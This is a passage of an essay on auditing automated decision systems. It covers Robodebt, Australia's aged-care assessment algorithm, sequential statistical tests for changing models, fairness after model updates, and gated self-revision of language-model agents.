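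The fault came to light because people challenged their own debts. From 2016 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, questioned the legal basis for averaging. In March 2017 one of its members, Terry Carney, gave full reasons for finding it unlawful, as The Canberra Times reported. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister in the next government said the earlier one could have appealed against such decisions or changed its policy but did neither. The scheme had been developed by the Department of Human Services, and the official who ran internal reviews there admitted to the inquiry that she had never read a 2017 ruling that the debts were unenforceable, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). The government stopped raising debts solely on the basis of averaging in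 November 2019, more than two and a half years after Carney's decision. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful that year, and a $1.2 billion settlement followed in 2020.

Opacity explains part of the delay. The formula was simple enough to check with a calculator, but outsiders didn't know for certain what it was. Whiteford told the ANU Reporter that he had warned about averaging in 2017 but had thought officials "can't possibly have done that". Inside government, the obstacle was unwillingness to act. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* records the commissioner's dismay at "dishonesty and collusion" to keep the scheme's lack of a legal basis from coming to light. It also lists the ombudsman's office and the tribunal among the bodies that failed to hinder the scheme.

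One advantage of the fixed formula was that Carney's reasoning about one person's debt applied to every debt that rested on averaging alone, because the software treated them all the same way. If the system had been adjusting its formula every month, the government could have answered that his ruling concerned a version it no longer used. But the fixed formula did not make anyone act on the ruling, and while nobody did, it repeated the same error for more people.

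Those who favour fixed criteria can also fairly object to Robodebt as a counterexample. They ask for a rule announced or at least committed to in advance, and the government never put this one up for scrutiny. The rule also lacked what Fuller calls congruence, because officials did not calculate income as the law required. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish significant social security rulings, and that the government consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, the government accepted the recommendations at least in principle, but on the last it promised only to consider such a body.

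### Aged care and the missing override

A rule can be lawful and correctly coded and still give a bad result in a case its drafters did not foresee. Officials working on paper can often make an exception in such a case, but not when the software's decision is final.

Australian assessors record an older person's needs in the Integrated Assessment Tool, and since November 2025 an algorithm has used the assessment to set the level of support the person receives at home. Assessors cannot change the result, even when they think it is plainly wrong. Complaints about this rose, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints against the federal government, examined the system. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that he found many of its outcomes inappropriate and concluded that the health department did not understand key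 parts of the legal framework it had created. One of his ten recommendations was to change the law so that assessors could override the algorithm when it makes a mistake. About 1.1 million people use home support, so even a low rate of bad results would affect many of them.

Anderson wrote that a reasonable person would lack confidence that the system was "fair and consistent". A fixed algorithm gives the same output whenever it receives the same answers, but that does not guarantee consistent treatment of people with similar needs. Two assessors may describe the same person differently, and two people with the same answers may need different amounts of help.

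The government promised an independent review for the first half of 2027. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that, about a year after the reforms began, a Senate committee went further and called for an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the result. The committee's interim report made 19 recommendations and covered two algorithms, one for the level of funding and one for how soon people receive it. Senators said the tools frequently underestimated people's needs. The committee was also concerned about a new priority mechanism for people with complex needs, which critics called inflexible, according to Head Topics' *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight*. The responsible minister, Sam Rae, blamed underspending in the programme on care providers' shortage of capacity. That may explain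 why people wait for care, but it does not address the complaint that assessors cannot correct a result they know to be wrong.

Citron had proposed in 2008 that agencies avoid this situation by not automating policies that call for discretion. If a statute provides that an official "may" do something, or lets people plead extenuating circumstances, she argued, a person should decide. She pointed out that Florida's benefits system worked this way for families who had reached the time limit on cash assistance. A caseworker interviewed the applicant by telephone, judged whether the family was suffering "hardship" and entered the answer, and the software processed the rest of the case.

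The usual defence of strict rules is that discretion lets in prejudice. An assessor who is free to adjust hours of care could give more to a likeable client and fewer to a rude one. Citron accepts that automation is preferable where the need for consistency outweighs the value of discretion. Where it does not, she suggests the software should require officials to enter their reasons and the weight they gave each factor.

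A fixed criterion can allow recorded overrides, because an exception for one client does not change the rule for the next. An auditor would check most decisions against the algorithm and the exceptions against their recorded reasons. The auditor could also check whether any assessor grants exceptions to one ethnic group far more often than to another. This is more work than recomputing every score, and some of the auditor's conclusions will be debatable, but a perfect match between scores and decisions is of little value if many of the scores are wrong.

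An override also does little good if nobody uses it. Caseworkers in Colorado, California and Texas reviewed and finalised their software's decisions, but the systems still made vast numbers of errors. Citron attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer instead of looking for evidence against it. Studies she cites found that people do this even when they suspect a malfunction, though training about the bias makes them more likely to question the result. If Australia gives assessors an override, it should check how often they use it.

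### Frozen models that auditors can test but not read

Colorado's tables, Robodebt's formula and the scoring of aged care needs are rules that people chose. A frozen neural network gets its criterion from data, and its individual parameters do not correspond to conditions a lawyer could look up, such as an income limit. Each parameter typically contributes a little to many decisions, and the effect of changing one depends on the others.

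Some agencies may already be moving in this direction. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues write that understaffed state agencies are experimenting with AI to administer benefits, and that one agency claimed its system "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. If such a system wrongly refused cancer patients, no one could trace the error to a line in a table. Programmers could retrain the model, which might change other answers too, or add a written exception on top of it.

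An auditor can still find the limit that applies to a particular applicant. Suppose the lender replaces its 40% limit with a frozen network that considers the debt-to-income ratio along with income, savings and time in the current job. The auditor enters the refused applicant's details and lowers only her ratio, step by step, until the model accepts her at 36.4%. When the auditor repeats the test for a man who has held his job longer, the model accepts him at any ratio up to 43%. Because the limit varies with the applicant's other details, the auditor has no single limit to compare with the law.

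The applicant learns from this test that a ratio of 36% would have been enough, which is useful to her. She does not learn why the model's limit for her is there, or whether the reason is lawful. The auditor also cannot find every limit. A form with 30 yes-or-no questions allows 2^30 combinations, about 1.07 billion, and a million tests would cover less than 0.1% of them. An auditor can often infer how a model will treat untested cases from similar ones, but cannot rely on this near an exception that applies to few people.

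Reading a rule has the greatest advantage over testing it when the exceptions are rare. If an error affects one applicant in 2,000, a random sample of 300 has only about a 14% chance of including an affected applicant. Someone reading a rule table could find the error without testing a single case. If the model is unreadable, the best substitute is to test it on hypothetical cases, as Citron proposed. A policy expert who knows about the cancer provision can write a case for it, but this method works only for exceptions that somebody thinks of.

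Supporters of fixed criteria reply that freezing the model makes these tests worth doing, because old results stay valid as the auditor adds new cases. If the model changed between tests, the auditor could not tell whether two applicants got different answers because they differed or because the model had been updated.

They can also ask whether the agency needed an unreadable model. Eligibility rules for public benefits are already written down, so having a system learn them from data makes them harder to inspect, with no obvious gain in accuracy over a well-tested table. Lenders have a better reason to learn their criteria from data, because no statute lists the signs that a borrower will repay. But if a readable model predicts repayment about as well, a lender that chooses an unreadable one creates much of its own audit problem.

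### Fixed texts that still need interpretation

People can disagree about what a criterion means even when it is written in plain language. Suppose a lender's rule is "refuse any applicant whose debt-to-income ratio is above 40%", and an applicant pays $1,600 a month on her debts, earns $3,900 in basic pay and usually earns another $310 in overtime. The rule does not define income. If overtime counts, her ratio is 38% and the lender should accept her, but if it doesn't, her ratio is 41% and the lender should refuse her.

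The difficulty grows when the text describes good conduct in general terms and a language model has to follow it. Companies that develop language models publish specifications, documents that set out how their models should behave. A specification stays the same until the company revises it, so it resembles a fixed criterion. But the model has to apply it to requests the company never considered, and an auditor then has to decide whether the model complied.

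*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) measured how much auditors of this kind can disagree. Three language models from different developers graded 5,000 responses for compliance with OpenAI's specification. Claude 4 Sonnet judged 48.1% of the responses to be problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. The sampling error on each figure is only about 1.4 percentage points either way, at 95% confidence. The graders differed by up to 12.6 points, and grading more responses would not remove that difference.

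Graders with similar totals can also disagree about individual responses. Gemini and o3 flagged almost the same share of responses, yet they gave the same verdict on only 76.8% of them. Claude agreed with Gemini on 72.4% and with o3 on 67.5%. When three graders split on a yes-or-no question, one disagrees with the other two, so each split counts as a disagreement in two of the three pairs. Half the sum of the three disagreement rates is therefore the share of responses on which the graders split, about 42%.

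Some of the agreement was also due to chance. Graders who flagged responses at random, at the average rate of 40%, would still agree about 52% of the time. The actual average was 72%. A statistic called Fleiss' kappa expresses the improvement over chance as a share of the largest improvement possible:

(0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The paper calls 0.42 moderate. In one of its examples, about loan underwriting algorithms, the graders disagreed about whether the specification required a disclaimer. In another, they disagreed about whether a response that deliberately gives only part of the information breaks the principle of being factual. People could reasonably disagree about either question.

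*SpecEval* (2025) is more encouraging. It tested models against their own developers' specifications, with a model from the same developer as the judge, and found a gap of nearly 20% between developers in how reliably their models complied. A developer's own model is hardly an independent auditor, but the results were not very different when the researchers averaged the scores of three judges from different developers.

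The choice of judge may have mattered less here because each *SpecEval* judge considered one statement from a specification at a time, along with examples of responses that complied with it and responses that did not. Courts reduce disagreement about statutes in a similar way, by publishing decisions that later judges can follow. But judges with similar average scores may still have disagreed about individual responses, and an applicant with a complaint cares about one response. Both papers tested models that their developers have since replaced, so the violation rates are weak evidence about current systems. The ambiguity in the text will probably last longer, since a newer model would also have to decide whether a partial answer is factual.

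Supporters of fixed criteria can respond to this kind of disagreement by specifying more. A lender can add a sentence about overtime. A developer can name someone to settle disputed readings, publish the rulings and add them to the specification as examples. Each ruling would leave less open to interpretation, though no list of rulings will cover every request. An operator using a language model hosted on its developer's computers would also have to know that the model had not changed while the instructions stayed fixed.

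### Insufficient or unnecessary

None of these cases shows that auditors could do without a fixed criterion. To show that, sceptics would need an example of a system whose criterion kept changing but whose decisions an auditor could check equally well. In Colorado and Robodebt, only people changed the rules, and investigators could identify the fault because they had a definite rule to compare with the law.

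Self-revision probably would not have corrected the errors either. If Colorado's system had learned from its own past decisions, it would have learned from its refusals of cancer patients and would probably have refused more of them. It would have needed an outside signal, such as successful appeals, to learn that the refusals were unlawful. Robodebt's officials received such a signal from the tribunal in 2017 and ignored it. A self-revising system would have received it only if those same officials had passed it on.

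The sceptics show that fixing a criterion achieves much less than it appears to. It lets an auditor check whether the software applied the rule, but the worst harm in these cases came from the rule itself. Someone outside the agency also has to compare the rule with the law, and the agency has to act on what they find. Fixing a criterion can even prolong harm if nobody is obliged to correct it, as happened to the cancer patients.

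A fixed criterion is also less useful to an auditor when nobody can read it. An auditor of a frozen neural network has to judge the criterion by the model's answers, much as they would with a system that keeps learning. With the frozen model, yesterday's answers still come from the same criterion as today's. How much of an advantage this is depends on whether an auditor can draw sound conclusions from results alone while the criterion changes.

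## The case for auditing results when criteria keep changing

People who favour auditing results would let the criterion change and measure the system's effects on people for as long as it runs. The lender's auditor would want to know how many borrowers defaulted, how many refused applicants would have repaid, and whether the mistakes fell mostly on one group. The auditor would not need to know whether the limit was 36% or 41% in a given week.

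One reason to audit results is that fixed criteria go out of date. Instacart's and Zillow's models went wrong because conditions changed, and a stricter check of the criterion would not have prevented that. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, point out that a simple model may work in stable markets but perform poorly in volatile ones, so its owner has good reason to replace it. They add that a full audit in a regulated setting can take several months. If every update had to wait for an audit, the owner would be running a model known to be out of date during those months.

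The other reason to audit results is that wrong results harm people even when the system follows its criteria. An audit that only checked Robodebt's calculations against the averaging formula could have passed every one, even though the debts were false. An audit of results would have compared the debts with what people actually owed.

Auditing results still requires a fixed standard, such as "no more than 5% of decisions are wrong", and someone has to define "wrong" without relying on the system's current criterion. In a benefits agency, an independent caseworker could re-decide a sample of cases under the law.

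Auditors also can't assume that updating helps. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) cites a long-term clinical study in which updating a model could narrow performance gaps between groups, widen them or leave them unchanged.

### Why an ordinary test fails under constant checking

An auditor who monitors a system continuously will want to check the evidence often, but ordinary statistical tests do not account for repeated checks. If an auditor runs a separate test every week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a system that complies all year has a 93% chance of setting off at least one. Pooling the data does not solve the problem. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that an auditor who keeps checking an ordinary test as the data accumulate is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

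A sequential test avoids this. The following version tests the claim that the error rate never exceeds 5%, and its design makes it good at noticing a rate of 20%:

1. Start a score at 1.
2. Draw a decision at random and have an independent reviewer judge whether it was wrong.
3. Multiply the score by 4 if the decision was wrong and by 0.842 if it was right.
4. Raise the alarm if the score reaches 20. Otherwise, draw another decision.

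Each multiplier is the probability of an outcome at a 20% error rate divided by its probability at a 5% error rate. For an error, this is 0.20 / 0.05 = 4, and for a correct decision it is 0.80 / 0.95 = 0.842. Two errors in a row raise the score only to 16, but a third raises it to 64 and sets off the alarm.

### Why false alarms stay rare when the criterion changes

It helps to think of the score as money. The auditor starts with $1 and bets all of it, case after case, against the claim that the error rate never exceeds 5%. If the rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is

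0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 0.2 + 0.8 = 1

The bet is fair, so the auditor breaks even on average, or loses if the rate is below 5%. If the auditor stops on reaching $20, and the chance of getting there were more than one in twenty, the auditor would end up with more than $1 on average, which is impossible with bets that are fair or worse. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%. This result, known as Ville's inequality, covers the whole run, so the auditor can check the results after every case.

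The calculation requires only that each decision has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, given everything that happened before it. It still holds if version 7 makes one decision with a 1% error rate and version 12 makes the next with a 5% error rate, even when the system has revised itself in response to earlier cases. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) proves the same kind of guarantee for a fairness test when the owner retrains the model between cases or the population changes.

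The claim under test applies to each version separately, so it is false if version 7 gets 8% of its decisions wrong, even if the other versions bring the year's average down to 4%.

### How fast the test finds a bad system

To see how quickly the score grows, it is easier to add logarithms than to multiply. Each error adds ln 4, or 1.386, and each correct decision subtracts 0.172. At a true error rate of 20%, the average gain per case is

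0.20 × 1.386 − 0.80 × 0.172 ≈ 0.14

The alarm is at ln 20, or about 3.0, and dividing that by 0.14 gives roughly 21 cases. The real average is nearer 25 because the score usually jumps past 20.

An audit of results detects a worse system after fewer cases. If a reviewer had checked randomly chosen Robodebt debts against payslips, and half had been wrong, the audit would have triggered an alarm after about six cases.

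Milder breaches take longer. At a true error rate of 15%, the same estimate gives 48 cases, and at 12% about 200.

### Why silence does not prove compliance

The score tends to fall when the error rate is below about 11%. A system that gets 10% of its decisions wrong makes errors at twice the permitted rate, but its score after 300 cases would typically be about 0.008. The auditor could use multipliers closer to 1, designed to detect a 10% error rate (2 for an error and 0.947 for a correct decision). That test would detect the 10% rate after about 145 cases, but it would take longer to detect a rate of 20%.

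A good record can also delay the detection of a later failure. Suppose a system is wrong exactly 5% of the time for 100 cases, then revises itself into a version that is wrong 20% of the time. By then the score has typically fallen to about 0.0001, so the alarm takes about 90 more cases to go off instead of 21.

The auditor could start again from 1 with each new version, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. For a lender with twelve versions, raising the alarm level from 20 to 240 keeps the combined chance of a false alarm within 5%. Catching a 20% error rate then takes about 39 cases from the faulty version, and the system may replace that version before it has decided that many. Zhou and colleagues describe a more flexible method that divides the auditor's starting money among bets that begin at different times, so some remains when a failure starts late.

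An auditor who wants positive evidence of compliance has to start by presuming that the system does not comply. If the auditor checks 60 cases from one version and finds no errors, the 3/n rule from the discussion of fixed criteria would put that version's error rate below about 5%.

### Testing for gaps between groups

Chugg and colleagues use the same kind of bet to test whether a system treats two groups, such as men and women, alike. In each round, the auditor bets on the difference between one decision from each group. With a bet of 0.2, the auditor's money grows by 20% if the system accepts the man and refuses the woman, shrinks by 20% if it does the reverse, and stays the same if both get the same answer. The bet is fair if both groups have the same acceptance rate. The size and direction of each new bet depend on earlier results. Finding a gap half as large takes roughly four times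 as many cases.

Chugg and colleagues compared the betting test with conventional tests on data about credit defaults, health insurance and the US census. Repeating an uncorrected conventional test on each new batch of data produced far too many false alarms. Correcting the test by tightening it with each batch mostly solved this, but the corrected test was usually slower than the betting test. In another experiment, a fair model made the first 400 decisions and an unfair one took over. The betting test stayed within its false-alarm limit, but the corrected conventional test sometimes did not. Chugg and colleagues acknowledge that the betting test is not guaranteed to raise an alarm if a gap opens and later closes, though in practice it will if the gap lasts long enough.

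*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) uses betting to detect changes in a language model's behaviour, and *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) applies betting to many streams of data at once.

### Searching for the groups a system fails

A low overall error rate can hide a group that the system treats badly. Auditors often search for such groups by following up whatever looks suspicious, and they may examine only 10 to 50 cases. An ordinary test does not allow for an auditor who chooses each case in light of the last. Zhou and colleagues designed theirs for this situation, and they test two null hypotheses at once:

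- The model's null hypothesis is that the system has no failure mode. A failure mode is a subgroup that makes up at least a set share of the population (5% in their experiments) and on which the system's average score falls below a set threshold.
- The auditor's null hypothesis is that the auditor's way of searching will find a failure mode. More exactly, from some point within the first m cases onwards, every subgroup the auditor picks scores below the threshold.

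Rejecting the model's null hypothesis means that the auditor has found a failure mode, while rejecting the auditor's means only that the system has passed this particular audit. At most one of the two null hypotheses can be true, so the auditor can test both without making either test stricter. Both can be false, as when a weak auditor searches in the wrong places. Zhou and colleagues prove that the two hypotheses become exact opposites as m grows if the auditor is good enough to converge on a failure mode whenever one exists. They also prove that, before case m, no valid test can be more likely to declare a pass correctly than to declare one wrongly.

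The score with multipliers of 4 and 0.842 illustrates the simplest of the four procedures. The most elaborate one also estimates the failure rate and allows for a late start.

Zhou and colleagues' first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions and simulated a system that was weak in chemistry. The most elaborate procedure was the best at finding the weakness. An auditor who already knew where it was could finish after as few as 15 to 25 questions. Auditors who followed a sampling plan fixed beforehand often missed the weakness and passed the system. The researchers warn that this could mislead people into thinking the system was robust. When the system had no weakness, no procedure produced a false alarm.

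The second experiment used a real system that extracts facts about patients' housing, drug use and other circumstances from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, above the researchers' 83% threshold. But agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and 11 of them fell below the threshold. The auditing program did not have access to each case's category, but it learned to concentrate on the categories with low agreement.

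Both experiments tested systems that stayed the same during the audit, as the method assumes. The reasoning about fair bets should carry over to a changing system if the claim is that no version ever has a failure mode. A pass is harder to carry over, because the auditor may have mostly searched versions that no longer run.

### Which updates leave an audited result unchanged

These tests detect a bad change after it has affected people. Ajarra and Basu ask which changes would leave an audit result unchanged. In their setup, the owner gives the auditor a random sample of cases with the current system's decisions, but does not show how the system works. The owner also declares the set of models it might switch to, called the strategic class. The auditor estimates the property under audit, then looks for models in that set with the same value, to within a tolerance ε. These models form the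 prospect class, and the owner can switch to any of them without changing the audit result.

The main property they study is statistical parity, the size of the gap between two groups' acceptance rates. Suppose the lender accepts 60% of men and 50% of women. An update that accepts 70% and 60% preserves the ten-point gap, while one that accepts 65% and 50% widens it to fifteen. An update that accepts 50% of men and 60% of women also preserves parity, because the definition ignores which group is ahead. An update that keeps both percentages but accepts different people preserves it too. An update can therefore preserve the property while changing many individual decisions and leaving in place a gap that was already too large.

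This permissiveness is partly deliberate. An earlier method by Tom Yan and Chicheng Zhang required a new model to give the same answers as the old one on selected audit cases. According to Ajarra and Basu, those cases constrained the model so tightly that the owner could not meaningfully update it.

They define two levels of success. A weak auditor finds one model in the declared set that matches the current system as closely as any model there can. A strong auditor finds all the matching models and no others. For a finite set of N models, the number of samples that is enough for a weak auditor is on the order of

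(18 / ε²) × ln(8N / δ)

where δ is the chance of failure the auditor will tolerate. Taken at face value, a set of 1,000 models, a tolerance of five percentage points and a 5% chance of failure call for about 86,000 samples. A set of a million models raises this only to about 136,000, but halving the tolerance quadruples it.

Most kinds of model have adjustable parameters, so the set is infinite and the auditor needs another measure of its size. The usual one is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that models in the set can sort into "accept" and "refuse" in every possible way. For straight lines on a plane it is three, because lines can sort three points in all eight ways but cannot do this for any four. Ajarra and Basu's SP dimension counts only the sortings that differ in how they treat the two groups. If n0 of the n points belong to one group and n1 to the other, the largest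 possible count is

2^n + n − 2^n0 − 2^n1

Two women and one man give a count of 8 + 3 − 4 − 2 = 5. In this small example, the count equals the number of possible differences between the women's acceptance rate and the man's (−100, −50, 0, 50 and 100 percentage points). The SP dimension, the base-2 logarithm of the largest count the set allows, is about 2.3 here.

Ajarra and Basu prove that a weak audit of statistical parity is possible only if the SP dimension is finite. It then needs at least on the order of SP / ε² samples, and a number on the order of

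32 / (a(1 − a)ε²) × max{ln(2/δ), 2 × SP × ln(32e/ε²)}

is enough, where a is the share of the samples that come from the first group. If that group supplies only 2% of the samples, the second figure is about 13 times as large as for two equal groups. The SP dimension is never larger than the VC dimension, so by this measure auditing a gap is no harder than learning the whole model. They concede, however, that the sample sizes are the same up to constant factors.

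A strong audit of an infinite set is generally impractical, so the paper instead draws a finite number of models from it and estimates the share that preserve the property. In its experiments, the original model was a logistic regression, and the possible replacements were neural networks or random forests. The experiments used COMPAS, a dataset about risk scores in criminal sentencing, and a dataset on school students' performance. With 1,000 samples, the paper reports estimating the share of suitable replacements to within half a percentage point. The evidence on the error is less clear, because the text puts it consistently below the tolerance of 0.005, while the summary of results gives 0.023 for COMPAS and 0.008 for the student data.

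The framework covers one announced update, and Ajarra and Basu leave repeated interaction to future work. A lender whose system revises itself every week would have to declare in advance every model the system might become. That is close to setting limits on revision. The next section covers tests for deciding which changes to allow.

### Whether updating made a system fairer

An operator may claim that its updates reduced a gap between groups. Ceross and Zhu examined how reliably an audit can check this. For each reporting period, the auditor gives the same labelled cases to the updated model and to a frozen copy of the original. The method requires cases that nobody has used for training or for deciding on an update. The auditor measures each model's gap between groups, subtracts the frozen model's gap from the updated model's, and averages the differences over all periods. A negative average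 means the gap was smaller with updating than it would have been without it.

The result comes with an interval that should contain the true change 95% of the time. Ceross and Zhu counted an audit as conclusive if the whole interval lay on one side of a margin of half a percentage point, or entirely within that margin. They simulated twenty histories of a model updated at fixed intervals and audited each one 100 times, with 1,250 cases in each of ten periods. They then applied three ways of calculating the interval to the same 2,000 audits. These are the results for the true-positive rate, which is the share of people with a positive outcome whom the model correctly identifies:

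| Type of interval | Contained the true change | Correct conclusions | Wrong conclusions | Inconclusive | Wrong share of conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 92.2% | 78 | 3 | 1,919 | 3.7% |
| Basic | 84.6% | 376 | 43 | 1,581 | 10.3% |
| Reduced-size basic | 78.6% | 508 | 64 | 1,428 | 11.2% |

All three come from the bootstrap, a method that redraws the data many times to see how much the estimate varies. The percentile interval takes the middle 95% of the redrawn estimates, and the basic interval is its mirror image around the original estimate. If the estimate is 2 and the percentile interval runs from 1 to 5, the basic interval runs from −1 to 3. The two have the same width but different endpoints, so the basic interval may clear the margin when the percentile interval does not.

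Switching from percentile to basic intervals gave almost five times as many correct conclusions and fourteen times as many wrong ones. Thirteen of the wrong ones were findings of a reduction that had not happened. With basic intervals, only about 2% of all audits were wrong. But an operator would probably publicise only conclusive results, and about one in ten of those was wrong. The difference between the last two figures in the table could be due to chance.

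The intervals also missed the true change because sampling noise makes a small gap look larger. Even if two groups have identical rates, almost every sample will show some difference, and the audit counts it as positive whichever group has the higher rate. In one of Ceross and Zhu's examples, the frozen model has no gap and the updated model has a gap of five points. With 500 cases from the smaller group and 2,000 from the larger, noise adds about two points to the frozen model's measured gap and almost nothing to the updated model's. The average measured increase is therefore about three points instead of five, and averaging ten periods makes the estimates cluster more tightly around three. In this setting, percentile intervals contained the true change in only 12% of audits, yet 58% of audits correctly declared an increase and none reached a wrong conclusion.

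A narrower gap is also not necessarily an improvement, because the gap can shrink when results get worse for the group that was ahead. In census data on employment, Ceross and Zhu found that updating reduced the average gap in false positives between Black and white people by 0.7 percentage points, but the false-positive rate for Black people rose by 0.6 points. When they weighted the same records to represent the population, updating widened the gap by 0.5 points.

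The main results come from exploratory simulations with simple models, so error rates may differ elsewhere. The comparison is still useful for auditing systems that change, as long as the operator has kept a working copy of the original system.

### Refused applicants and missing outcomes

All these methods require knowing whether the decision was right. A lender learns whether the people it accepted repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. Suppose that after the cut to 36%, the lender refuses 600 people with ratios between 36% and 40%, and 4% of the borrowers it accepts default. The default rate among the 600 could have been 2% or 30%, and the repayment records would look the same.

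This problem arises when the right answer depends on something that happens only after an applicant is accepted, as in lending and hiring. Other audits avoid it. A reviewer at a benefits agency can work out from a refused applicant's file whether she was eligible, and a check for statistical parity requires only the decisions and each person's group.

The usual reply is to approve some cases at random. If the lender accepts one in ten of those 600 applicants, it makes 60 loans. If three default, the estimated rate is 5%, close to the rate among other borrowers, and the auditor would suspect that the cut was a mistake. The sample is small, though, so it is also consistent with a true rate as high as 14%.

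Chugg and colleagues show how to include such cases in a continuous test. A case gets more weight the less likely it was to enter the sample, so a randomly approved applicant stands for several similar applicants who were refused. The auditor has to know these probabilities, and none can be zero. If the lender never approves anyone with a ratio above 50%, the auditor learns nothing about such people. Very rare approvals also need large weights, and the upper bound on the time to an alarm grows with the square of the largest weight.

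Under random approval, two applicants with identical files can get different decisions. Procedural regularity allows this if no interested party controls the draw. The lender has to accept some extra losses, and a borrower who defaults may be worse off than if the lender had refused her. Random release of prisoners would be much harder to defend.

Revising the criteria can fill some of the gap. When version 12 raises the limit to 41%, people with a ratio of 38% get loans, and auditors can see whether they repay. This is weaker evidence than random approval, since those people may repay only because the economy has improved.

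Repayment also takes time. If the lender judges a loan after twelve months and revises its limit every month, an alarm always concerns a version of the limit that is twelve revisions old. Even if the test needs only 25 cases, the auditor still has to wait twelve months for their outcomes.

### Decisions that shape the data

Missing outcomes affect the system's learning as well as the audit. Suppose the system cut its limit to 36% in response to one bad month. It then makes no loans to applicants between 36% and 40%, so it gets no new evidence that they would repay, and it may keep the lower limit indefinitely. If the limit had been too high, defaults would have shown the mistake. A system that learns only from the people it accepts therefore tends to correct criteria that are too lenient but keep those that are too strict.

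Decisions can also change outcomes. If the lender refuses most small businesses in a town, some may close and lay off staff, who then default on their existing loans. The system would count these defaults as confirmation that the town is a bad risk.

The sequential test still limits false alarms under these conditions because it allows each decision to depend on everything that came before. The meaning of an alarm, or of no alarm, is less certain. Ceross and Zhu note that when a model's decisions affect later outcomes, or which outcomes anyone observes, working out the effect of deploying it requires further assumptions.

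Random approvals can also improve the system, since they provide data on people it would otherwise refuse. The lender should keep some of them out of training so that the auditor has cases the system was not trained on. A few random loans will not show how easier credit would have affected the town as a whole. To measure that, the lender would have to vary its policy between whole towns and compare them.

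### Good averages and individual refusals

A lender could pass every one of these audits and still be unable to tell the applicant with a ratio of 38% whether its decision about her was wrong. If 3% of its decisions are wrong, the system meets the 5% standard, but hers could be among that 3%. Some laws, including Colorado's, impose duties that apply to each individual decision, as a later section explains.

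Supporters of auditing results can reply that individual complaints miss many problems. Many people never appeal, and an applicant who sees only her own refusal cannot tell that the system refuses people like her too often. Auditors searching for failure modes can look beyond the overall results to smaller groups, such as applicants with a ratio between 36% and 40% and a steady job. But each group must be large enough to sample, so auditors cannot narrow the search to one person.

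An alarm can still help her if the lender then has to reopen the decisions that led to it. If random approvals showed that people between 36% and 40% repay as reliably as other borrowers, the lender could offer a new decision to everyone it had refused in that range. It would need records of who those people were, but it wouldn't need to know why the system had lowered the limit. If she wants to know whether the lender applied its own rule to her correctly, someone has to recover version 7.

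## The case for self-revision within limits set in advance

An audit of results can show that a new lending limit turns away good borrowers, but only after the lender has refused some of them. People who take the fourth position want to stop a bad change before it affects anyone. They let the system revise its criterion, but they fix the rule that determines which revisions may take effect. Only an authorised person may amend that rule, so the auditor has a fixed standard even when the criterion changes.

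Suppose the lender's revision rule lets the system move its limit one percentage point at a time, from 38% to 42%. An auditor could find the cut to 36% illegitimate without deciding whether 36% was a sensible limit. If the limit has to be a whole number, a lawyer could also review all five permitted limits before the system goes live. The law on predetermined changes, covered in a later section, rests on a similar idea.

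### Hart's rules of change

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a community with rules about what people must do but none about how to change those rules. Its customs could shift slowly as habits changed, but nobody could deliberately repeal one that had stopped making sense. Hart's remedy was to add rules of change, which give a person or body the power to introduce new rules and remove old ones, often by a set procedure. A lawyer can check whether a parliament followed the procedure for passing a tax without having a view on the tax.

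A self-revising system resembles a ministry more than a parliament. A parliament might let a ministry set a passport fee between $50 and $80 but keep the power to change that range. A $90 fee would then be invalid even if it were reasonable, and a $70 fee would be valid but might still be a poor choice. Similarly, an auditor who finds that a change followed the revision rule must still check whether the new criterion is lawful and sensible.

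The revision rule is itself a fixed criterion, which the gate applies to changes instead of applicants. With five permitted limits, this position is nearly the same as fixing the criterion, since people have in effect approved each limit in advance. The two approaches differ more when the range of permitted changes is too large for anyone to review. An agent that writes its own instructions in English could produce countless texts, so people can only decide beforehand what tests a text must pass.

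### How a change gets through the gate

Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, sets out a detailed design for agents that help banks process credit applications. It works as follows:

1. People choose what the system may edit. Akhtyamov allows edits only to the harness, meaning the instructions, tool settings and software components around a language model, and freezes the model itself.
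2. The system proposes an edit in response to a group of similar errors.
3. The gate tests the edit on past cases with known correct answers.
4. The gate records the old version, the new version, the reason for the edit, the test result and the decision. It does this before any edit takes effect, and it records rejections too.
5. The edit takes effect. If it turns out badly, the operator restores the previous version.

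An operator can also require a person's approval before the last step. The system must not be able to edit the gate, the past cases, the method of scoring them or the records.

Akhtyamov limits edits to the harness because a reviewer can compare two texts line by line and link each difference to a cause and a test. Retraining shifts many parameters at once, and nobody can break the result down into named changes. However, the restriction prevents the system from learning anything that instructions and components cannot express. A full record of edits also may not be enough to reproduce an old decision, as the next section discusses.

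The auditor of such a system checks that each version was produced from the previous one by an admitted edit. For a sample of edits, the auditor reruns the test to check that the gate decided correctly. The auditor also has to judge the revision rule itself, including whether the past cases are representative and their answers are correct.

### Akhtyamov's simulated screening system

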